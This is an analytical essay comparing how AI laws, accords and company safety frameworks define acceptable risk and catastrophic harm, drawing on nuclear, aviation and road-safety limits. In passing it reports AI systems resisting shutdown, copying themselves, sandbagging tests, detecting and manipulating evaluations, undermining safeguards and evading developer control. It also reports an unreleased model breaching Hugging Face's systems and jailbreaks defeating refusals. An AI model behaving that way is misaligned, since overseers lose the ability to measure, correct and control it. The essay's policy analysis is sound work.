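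The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). All signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks.

For each of these four risks, the company defines risk tiers, described mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. In biology, for example, a lower tier might be the ability to explain to a novice why a laboratory step failed, and a higher tier the ability to guide the novice through the whole process. The company must also estimate when models will reach higher tiers, and a template that METR (2025) based on the Code has a heading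 for this estimate.

Next, the company explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For example, it might accept the lower biology tier with monitoring, and the higher one only if it also restricts access to approved laboratories. It must then justify why following these rules keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. For risks outside the four, it can use another kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

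When the company applies its criteria to a model, it must include a safety margin appropriate to the risk. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model may improve after the assessment (for instance, when someone connects it to better tools), that the tests may have missed some of what it can do, and that users may get around the safeguards or switch them off. If a biology model falls just short of the higher tier in tests, the company should probably treat it as having reached that tier. However, the Code does not specify how big the margin should be, so the company decides how close to the tier a model must be to be treated this way.

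According to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to using the assessment to decide "whether or not to proceed" with developing, releasing or using the model. They may proceed only if its risks are acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and then repeat the assessment from the beginning before it continues.

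Under the Code, a company must stop development or release unless the risk is acceptable. This rule is somewhat circular, because the company judges acceptability by criteria it wrote itself. It must argue that its criteria are good enough, but the Code gives no independent account of "acceptable" to compare them with. Two companies could therefore set different limits for the same danger and both follow the Code.

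Signatories would all have to persuade the same AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They send it a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, how much margin they kept, and under what conditions their reasoning would no longer hold. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to demand information, evaluate a model itself, fine the company, and require it to restrict or withdraw the model. A company in the EU therefore sets the acceptable level of risk first, but the Commission can reject it. If the Commission did so often enough, companies would gradually learn from its decisions where the limit was.

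### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

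The law sets no numerical probability at which a risk becomes "material". More importantly, the definition determines which risks a developer must write about and doesn't limit the risks it may take. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they define capability thresholds, apply safeguards, and review whether the safeguards are adequate before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not define "adequate". These developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally.

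In principle, a company could publish and follow a framework that accepts a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe and still comply with SB 53. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, so the company could not legally lie about the risk it accepts. Companies are unlikely to publish such a framework because customers, journalists and legislators would read it. SB 53 relies on that kind of pressure to keep frameworks strict.

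New York came close to setting its own limit. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally banned large developers from releasing a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments that Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, removed the ban, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also removed a requirement for yearly independent audits and replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

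Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Hochul signed the original bill, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She was criticizing the whole bill, but her objection fits the "unreasonable risk" test well, because a developer could not have known in advance which risks a court would find unreasonable. Courts have many earlier cases to guide them when they decide what is reasonable in ordinary negligence cases, but hardly any for frontier AI. ISO 26262 uses almost the same words for cars and makes them workable with its hazard ratings. Instead of deleting the test, New York could have kept the ban and had a regulator write similar rules, especially since the amended Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules.

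The remaining text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California's requires only a description of how they approach it. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for failing to follow their own frameworks, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

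New York also forbids large developers to develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state until they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a company can file one without showing that its model is safe. The Act leaves duties under other laws in place, so the victim of an accident might still sue for negligence, and a court would have to decide whether the developer had been careful enough.

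### The White House accord and the Paris Call

The federal government has preferred agreements with AI companies to regulation, an approach the vice president praised, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a joint commitment to four layers of controls. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company will have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team will check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator will check this independently, and a committee of the board will oversee both.

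Under the accord, the internal team and the outside auditor both have to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is different from establishing whether the risk is low enough. Suppose a company intends its monitoring to catch nine in ten attempts to get help with a pathogen, and it does. The auditor can truthfully report that the controls are operating as intended, even if letting one attempt in ten through is far too dangerous. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules that other people wrote, but the accord gives AI auditors no such rules and sets no limit on risk.

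Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord also does not define who is qualified to act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to examine so little that a good result means almost nothing. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord's text does leave these points undefined.

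In early December the six companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. These standards are internal to each company, and the published commitments don't require the six to be equally strict or set a level of risk that they must achieve. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the September deal as "police yourselves". The companies also promised in September to meet regularly to work out updated safety standards, so a common limit could still emerge. For now, the commitments are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for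 finishing their work.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, is looser still. According to The Next Web, its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but they set no common limit on risk. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

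### Who sets the level?

| Instrument | Test | Who fixes the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | No intolerable risk | Society in theory; in practice, the committee writing a standard or the manufacturer |
| IEC 61508 | No unacceptable risk | Whoever decides how much risk the safety system must remove |
| ISO 26262 | No unreasonable risk | The standards committee in part, through its hazard ratings; otherwise the carmaker |
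| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Remaining risk within tolerance | The organisation |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk acceptable, with a margin | The developer, subject to the Commission |
| California SB 53 | Developer publishes and follows a framework | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer publishes and follows a framework | The developer |
| White House accord | Controls operate as intended | The developer |
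| Paris Call | None | Nobody |

One objection is that the developer judges its own conduct. In 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter warning that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". A committee of the California State Assembly quoted the letter in its analysis of a bill on frontier AI. The state laws may make the problem worse, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. A company that finds its framework too strict can also change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

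In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature explained that it chose this design because transparency would let the state "leverage industry expertise" and build evidence while the technology changes quickly. Large developers were already publishing frameworks, but not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information, so the legislature made reporting compulsory. It also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. The EU Code similarly leaves room for judgement because researchers are still working out the best ways to assess and reduce these risks.

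There was also a shortage of AI auditors. An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly outside audits of developers, but only from 2030, to give what a California State Assembly committee called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. California's expert working group had recommended outside audits, but neither California's final law nor New York's includes them, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. The proposed audits would have tested whether a company followed its own protocols, which would have made the developer's claims of compliance more reliable while still letting it choose its own level of safety.

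Developers know their models best, which is a good reason to have them measure the risk. It is a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk the public should bear, since Lowrance gave that decision to the public or its representatives. A legislature can decide that a 1 in 100 chance of a thousand deaths is too high without understanding how a model works.

The better defence of the laws for not setting a numerical limit on risk is that the limit would be hard to enforce. If nobody can yet estimate the chance of a catastrophe to within a factor of ten, a prosecutor could rarely prove that a developer had exceeded it. It makes some sense to collect evidence first and set a limit later, provided that somebody does return to the question. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions that determine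 which models and companies the law covers. From 2028, the annual report by New York's regulator can recommend any change to that state's Act, including a limit on risk.

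## Which harms must be absent?

Calling a model "safe" in the absolute sense means promising that it will never cause some specified harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make no such promise in their frameworks, and Anthropic explicitly declines to. It expects to keep the risk of sabotage by its own AI systems low, but says it "cannot make guarantees" because the systems may learn to detect and manipulate its tests. It also says it cannot, on its own, guarantee the safety of a model that could automate AI research.

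The three companies instead promise to take certain steps themselves, such as adding safeguards and judging the remaining risk before a release. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. A developer could keep all these promises and its model could still contribute to a disaster.

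One claim OpenAI might make about its safeguards is that monitors will catch malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". This implies that OpenAI would accept some smaller scale of harm, at least until its monitors catch those users. These frameworks therefore separate the harms they exist to prevent from those that each company leaves to its other policies.

### Where severe harm begins

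OpenAI has two such boundaries. The Preparedness Framework sets one at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. These figures come from California's law, which, unlike OpenAI's wording, also counts serious injuries. If "thousands" means at least two thousand, the two boundaries differ by a factor of forty for deaths and about two hundred for money. OpenAI acknowledges that the documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and says the Preparedness Framework reflects its own practice and not a legal minimum.

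Anthropic gives no figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe harms that advanced AI could cause. Its examples are threats to human existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". These don't fit the plain meaning very well, because most people would also call a plane crash that killed 200 passengers a catastrophe. Anthropic is more specific about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where it means events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people.

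Google DeepMind distinguishes "severe" harm from harm that is "significant but not severe", also without giving figures for either. Its critical thresholds are for severe harm. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds, but only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that might undermine human control. Cyberattack and manipulation have no lower threshold.

Suppose an attacker follows a model's advice and releases poison gas in a railway station, killing 200 people. Or suppose the attacker uses the model to shut down the computers of several hospitals, and 200 patients die. Both attacks cause few other serious injuries and well under $1 billion in damage.

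| Document | Gas attack, 200 dead | Cyberattack on hospitals, 200 dead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Counts | Counts |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Too small | Too small |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Too small, judging by its examples | Too small, and no threshold for cyberattack |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Probably counts, at least as "significant" | Counts only if 200 deaths are "severe" |

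Oddly, the same number of deaths might count under Google DeepMind's framework if the weapon is gas but not if it is software. California's law has a similar gap, because it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, which excludes attacks that a person directs.

The table exaggerates the practical differences for the gas attack. Developers use their definitions of harm to decide which dangers to look for, but set thresholds by what a model can do. OpenAI's High threshold applies to a model that helps novices create known chemical threats, however many people a particular attack kills. In 1995 a Japanese cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending thousands to hospital. A purer batch could have killed far more. A model that can help make the impure batch might well help make the purer one, so safeguards against the larger attack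 would also protect people from the smaller one. If a developer leaves out a whole category of harm, people get no such incidental protection from it.

### Why the scope is narrow

OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set a high bar so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Anthropic similarly wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. It addresses other risks through its usage policy and its research on how AI affects society.

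There is a good practical argument for this. A safety framework can require a company to stop work on a model, which is very expensive. Huge numbers of people use these models, and some of them are criminals. A company that had to stop whenever a model might contribute to somebody's death would never release anything or, more likely, would find a way around the rule. It is easier to believe that a company will obey the rule if it applies only to extreme cases.

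The size of the harm is only one of five criteria OpenAI uses to choose its "tracked categories", the dangers it measures before each major release and prepares safeguards against. The danger must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI counts an old kind of harm as "new" if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a less capable attacker. Cyberattacks can qualify in this way, so cybersecurity is a tracked category, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. Unlike an attack with code or weapons, speeding up AI research doesn't itself injure anyone. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because new abilities might then appear faster than the company could find and control their risks.

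The requirement that a danger be measurable can exclude even a severe one, such as a nuclear explosion in a city. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to its "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI's reasons were that making a working weapon takes scarce materials and secret knowledge, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The first reason suggests that the risk is low, but the second suggests that OpenAI doesn't know how high it is. A threshold that nobody can test for may be useless, but readers can't tell from a danger's absence from the tracked categories whether the company thinks it is small or just hard to measure.

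The other research categories mostly cover what a model might do on its own: act for long periods without direction, copy itself and resist shutdown, hide its abilities in tests, or undermine its safeguards. OpenAI still considers these abilities. For example, if a model above a tracked threshold can undermine safeguards, the company's argument for releasing it has to take that into account. But the ability to copy itself and resist shutdown would not by itself put a model above a threshold.

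### What falls outside

OpenAI's first framework included persuasion as a tracked category, with the top level defined as a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in version 2 because persuasion did not fit the criteria, but it did not specify which one persuasion failed. The company now addresses persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying and by investigating influence operations. It thinks many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels that show where content came from.

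Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this in the LessWrong essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz agrees that society should deal with much everyday persuasion, but argues that it could hardly cope with a model that can talk almost anyone into almost anything, and that a company should track dangers long before they become problems. The objection is strong for extreme persuasion, because a warning after release might come too late.

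OpenAI's governance framework covers manipulation because the EU Code requires signatories to assess it. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers, because it thinks monitoring after release works better than testing before it. Google DeepMind has a threshold, also exploratory, for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It recommends at most moderately strict security for these models, partly because the harm would develop slowly, giving society time to defend itself.

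Slow or scattered harm is hard to fit into any of these definitions. Suppose criminals use a model to commit a million frauds of $200,000 each. The $200 billion total is large enough to count under the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI might still not track the danger, because banks and the police could respond as the losses grew. No single fraud would reach the $1 billion threshold in the governance framework, whereas one theft of $1.5 billion would. OpenAI's wording there also allows for other severe harms but gives no figure for them.

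The defence, which often holds, is that people can notice and correct a slow harm, while an epidemic gives them no second chance. It is less convincing when the harm damages people's ability to notice it, as a long campaign of manipulation might.

Smaller incidents can also reveal a larger danger. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems. As far as anyone has reported, the breach killed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so it met neither of OpenAI's definitions of severe harm. OpenAI still decided to rewrite its framework, partly because of the breach.

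Finally, developers consider risks that nobody has listed. In its first framework, OpenAI planned a continuing search for unknown categories of risk. Version 2 promises to review the categories periodically and when OpenAI learns something significant. Google DeepMind also keeps looking for new areas of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats the completeness of its threat modelling for misaligned AI as a claim that needs an argument, which is better than assuming it.

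### Safety through inability

One of Google DeepMind's rules comes close to the absolute sense of "safe". The company accepts any model below all its thresholds because it considers such a model too weak to help much in causing significant or severe harm. If that is right, it hardly matters whether users get around the model's refusals or thieves steal its weights.

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, works out the minimum abilities a model would need for them, and sets its critical thresholds there. A model without those abilities can't cause harm in any of those ways, but it might cause harm in a way that isn't on the list. For example, a model that knows too little biology to guide a novice might help the novice deceive a biologist into doing the work. A model below the threshold may still give an attacker some help, too.

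The developer also has to know that the model lacks the abilities. Failure on an easy task can be good evidence, because a model that cannot explain why a simple cell culture died is unlikely to guide anyone through making a weapon. OpenAI relies on this reasoning when it uses tests to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, and it notes that a model may pass the tests without having reached it. But OpenAI treats each round of testing as only a lower bound on what the model can do, so a failed test cannot prove that an ability is absent.

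Failing a test is even weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model underperforms deliberately. Where this may be happening, OpenAI proposes using better methods to draw out the model's abilities, or making a cautious estimate of how well it could have done. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Abilities might also change suddenly as models grow.

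OpenAI has already made a mistake of this kind. According to Constantin, the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. Assuming that a model can't do something is especially dangerous when that assumption is also the reason for leaving out other safeguards.

### Can an unattainable goal guide action?

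Road safety policy can use the absolute sense differently, as a goal. In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. Sweden has never come close to zero. About 540 people died on its roads in 1997 and about 470 in 2007, by which time the government had hoped to halve the number. In 2020, a pandemic year, just over 200 died.

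Karin Edvardsson and Sven Ove Hansson argued in *When Is a Goal Rational?* (2005) that the point of a goal is to help people get closer to it, so a good goal is precise, lets people check their progress, can at least be approached, and motivates them. Zero deaths does rather well by these criteria, because everybody knows what it means and the authorities can count the deaths each year.

Vision Zero also led engineers to assume that people will make mistakes and to try to design roads on which those mistakes are not fatal. Where cars and pedestrians mix, for example, the recommended speed limit is about 30 kilometres an hour, because most pedestrians survive a collision at that speed. Under Vision Zero, the people who design and run the road system bear the ultimate responsibility for its safety, even when a driver acts foolishly.

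The main objection to Vision Zero is its cost. Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, argued in 1999 that eliminating road deaths could use up so much money that more people would die overall. In practice, Sweden works toward zero through interim targets and keeps its roads open even though people still die on them, so the objection is less serious than it would be if Vision Zero required Sweden to reach zero at any price.

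Developers use a safety framework to decide whether to release a particular model, and zero risk is useless as a condition for release because no capable model would meet it. Zero could still be a useful goal, but not as a count of catastrophes. If no AI model has yet helped to kill thousands of people, that count is already zero, and it would stay there while the danger grew. Developers would do better to aim for zero of something more frequent, such as successful attempts to get a model's help with a pathogen, or powerful models running without monitoring. They would then have to explain each failure, even if nobody was hurt.

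Anthropic already separates goals from commitments. The goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are meant to be "ambitious, yet achievable", and it publicly grades its own progress on them. Its recommendations for the whole industry are closer to Vision Zero. Anthropic calls them its "north star" but does not commit to following them unilaterally. By Edvardsson and Hansson's criteria, the weakness of these recommendations is that they are imprecise. Nobody can tell how far the industry is from keeping catastrophic risks "reliably low" without knowing how low that is, whereas Swedish officials can measure their progress toward zero by counting road deaths.

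## How unlikely must a catastrophe be?

A developer that cannot promise zero harm can still promise that harm is unlikely. Engineers who certify aircraft and reactors do this, and they specify how unlikely the harm must be. In their current frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (2026) discuss the likelihood of a catastrophe without saying what likelihood would be too high. Google DeepMind asks only for "an acceptable level" of risk.

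### Words in place of a limit

Anthropic's phrase "reliably low" could mean a probability of 1 in 100 a year or 1 in a million. The company also wants developers to argue that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, which compares the risk with a baseline that Anthropic does not estimate. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, the chance would be ten times as high but still small. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends stating any increase in absolute terms, and points out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

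OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it estimates the "severity and probability of harm" from weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, but the framework contains no estimate and no limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI a score of 0% for expressing its risk tolerance fully in numbers.

Developers describe in some detail what a dangerous model can do, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk instead of expressing risk as the likelihood and severity of harm. This proxy leaves out other things that affect risk, such as who can use the model. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is more dangerous if a million strangers can use it than if fifty vetted biologists can, even though its abilities are the same. Koessler and colleagues note that the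 proxy can also make a developer too strict, because an ability that could lead to disaster may be very unlikely to do so.

The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, explains that frameworks typically use two kinds of threshold in sequence. The first is a capability threshold, and the second, for acceptable deployment, determines whether the developer may go ahead. A limit on probability would belong in the second, where developers write "sufficiently" and "acceptable".

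Even the capability thresholds are hard to apply without numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises "meaningful uplift" as too imprecise to enforce consistently, and Anthropic has had this problem with its own wording. As Anterola, Ball and colleagues report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the company wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had passed the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It also admitted that "many models already" gave the "significant help" described in the higher threshold, if that wording was taken literally. Anthropic rewrote the higher threshold the next month.

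### Pass marks and risk scores

For a while xAI did publish numbers. Its December 2025 framework set two "risk acceptance criteria" for releasing a model (xAI, 2025). The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 50% on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

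Neither number is the probability that somebody gets hurt. To estimate the chance of an attack from the 1 in 20, xAI would need to know how many people try, how often, whether the answers are useful, and how many of those people could do the rest of the work. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a user who tried fourteen times would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one answer. A user with a working jailbreak might get nearly all of them. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on an earlier xAI framework that used the same two figures, objects that xAI did not specify whether the 1 in 20 applied with or without jailbreaks.

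The MASK figure has even less to do with catastrophe. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass, and one that failed might have no means of harming anyone. xAI also seems to have applied this criterion loosely. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the company's argument that the MASK results of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, were not a serious concern because xAI did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, although the criterion had no such exception.

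In December 2025 xAI planned to add more such thresholds, but its June 2026 framework drops both existing ones. xAI now promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm by "state-of-the-art" methods, although it thinks the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are hard to predict. This is an improvement in one way, because the probability of harm is the right thing to estimate. But xAI gives no figure for the probability it would accept, so outsiders have even less to hold the company to than they had under the old thresholds, which were poor.

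NVIDIA scores each model's risk from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its level of autonomy, and the highest of the three becomes the model's overall score. On capabilities, for example, a model that detects objects in images scores 1, and one that helps discover molecules scores 3. The scores rank models by risk, which helps in deciding which ones need the most attention, but they don't measure how likely harm is. A score of 4 doesn't mean that a model is twice as likely to cause harm as one that scores 2.

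### Limits in other industries

Koessler and colleagues collected numerical limits from several industries. The table adds the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's working target for core damage, an accident in which a reactor's fuel overheats and may melt.

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
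| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | Accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion per year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

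When the risk from nuclear power falls between the two British limits, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Suppose a filter would prevent one death a year on average, and the authorities value that benefit at £2 million. The operator would have to buy the filter for £2 million and probably for £5 million, but not for £500 million. The rule comes from a British law of 1974, and regulators in shipping and aerospace now use it too. Critics say it is vague and encourages too much caution.

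OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" sounds a little like ALARP, but OpenAI does not specify when a further safeguard would cost too much, or set a numerical upper limit on risk. British regulators need a limit that applies regardless of cost, because ALARP alone would allow a very dangerous plant to keep running if every remaining improvement were too expensive. For workers, who take on the risk as part of a paid job, the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, ten times the limit for the public.

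The British limits for nuclear power apply to the risk to one person, which makes them a poor model for AI. A nuclear plant mainly endangers people who live near it, but an engineered pandemic could reach almost anyone. If each of the world's roughly 8 billion people faced a "broadly acceptable" 1 in a million chance of death every year, about 8,000 would die in an average year. A 1 in a million yearly chance that everyone dies would give each person the same risk. Few people would call that risk of extinction broadly acceptable, so a limit for AI must also account for how many people could die at once.

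Some regulators do set limits of that kind, but their limits differ widely. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the Swiss limits in the table are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones. If a government copied another industry's limit for AI, the result would depend largely on which industry it chose.

The aviation limit is strict because aircraft fly so much. If a failure of this type had exactly the permitted probability, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would suffer one about every twenty years. Engineers cannot observe such a rare failure in advance, so they calculate its probability from the failure rates of the parts. If three independent systems each fail about once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft can fly with any one of them, all three should fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation is valid only if the systems fail independently, and AI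 safeguards often don't, since one prompt may get past a model's refusals, the classifier that screens its answers and the monitor that watches the account.

The target for core damage is a more promising model. Core damage need not kill anyone, because the containment building may hold, but the worst accidents cannot happen without it, and it is easier to analyse than the deaths. With 400 reactors at this target, one would suffer core damage about every 25 years. An AI developer could similarly limit how often a novice gets complete and correct help with a pathogen, even if it cannot estimate how many such novices would go on to kill people. Koessler and colleagues note that the likelihood of such an intermediate event is usually easier to estimate, but that deciding how much of it to allow is harder.

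### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues distinguish a capability threshold from a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. They would use the risk threshold mainly to set the capability threshold. For example, a government might decide that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The developer would map out how a model could contribute to such an attack, estimate how this chance grows with the model's abilities, and set the capability threshold at the level where the added chance passes 1 in 10,000. In everyday decisions the developer would mostly use capability tests, which are much more reliable than risk estimates.

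Koessler and colleagues do not propose a numerical limit on risk. Regulators have usually set such limits by copying those of other industries, looking at the risks people already accept in activities like driving, or weighing costs against benefits. Koessler and colleagues think the last method may be necessary for AI, because no other industry may offer comparable benefits. They want regulators to set the limit if possible, since companies have less legitimacy and worse incentives when much of the risk falls on other people.

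A limit also needs a period and a list of the harms it covers. A twelve-month period would suit a company's yearly planning, but it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to make. A limit that covers fewer kinds of accident should be stricter. US regulators used to allow a rocket launch a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the previous total of 90 in a million.

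A risk threshold lets a developer compare different dangers. Without one, a company might spend heavily to remove a small remaining biological risk while accepting a much larger risk from cyberattacks. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder for executives to see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

More recent proposals try to supply the missing numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events with a probability for each event given the ones that lead to it. An analyst can use them to combine evidence about factors such as the attackers, their targets and the model's abilities, and to see how a change in one affects the chance of damage.

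Anterola and colleagues measure expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the average damage when it does (h). They do this with and without AI, and take the difference:

extra harm = N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀

where 1 means with AI and 0 means without. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, a tenth succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $100 million. If AI doubles both the attempts and the success rate, the total becomes $400 million, so the extra harm is $300 million.

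One calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. By this calculation, if anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 over the internet, the extra harm would be about $68 billion a year. To stay below the reference limit of $1 billion, a developer would have to cut the model's exposure to misuse to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Only internal use clearly met that standard.

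Anterola and colleagues stress that these figures are illustrative. They chose the inputs themselves and fitted the breakdown by type of attack to the $500 billion total. Their conclusion about public access would hold even with the lowest estimate of cybercrime, which gives nearly $14 billion, or if defenders used AI to cancel out all the extra harm from phishing, email fraud and common malware, which would leave about $18 billion. But the $1 billion limit is doubtful. It comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident, while they apply it to a year of cybercrime around the world, most of it in small amounts. The result may mean that the limit is too strict for this purpose, not that public access is unacceptable.

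Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed capability threshold on test results rather than the dollar figures. Their lowest threshold for cyberattack applies once a model completes all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 according to an April 2026 report, and in 6 of 10 in a more recent evaluation. No earlier model had done so. The test conditions and the number of attempts have to be the same for every company, because a model that fails with a small computing budget may succeed with a larger one. The threshold applies when the lower end of a statistical interval for the success rate is above zero, and with the interval they use, one success is enough.

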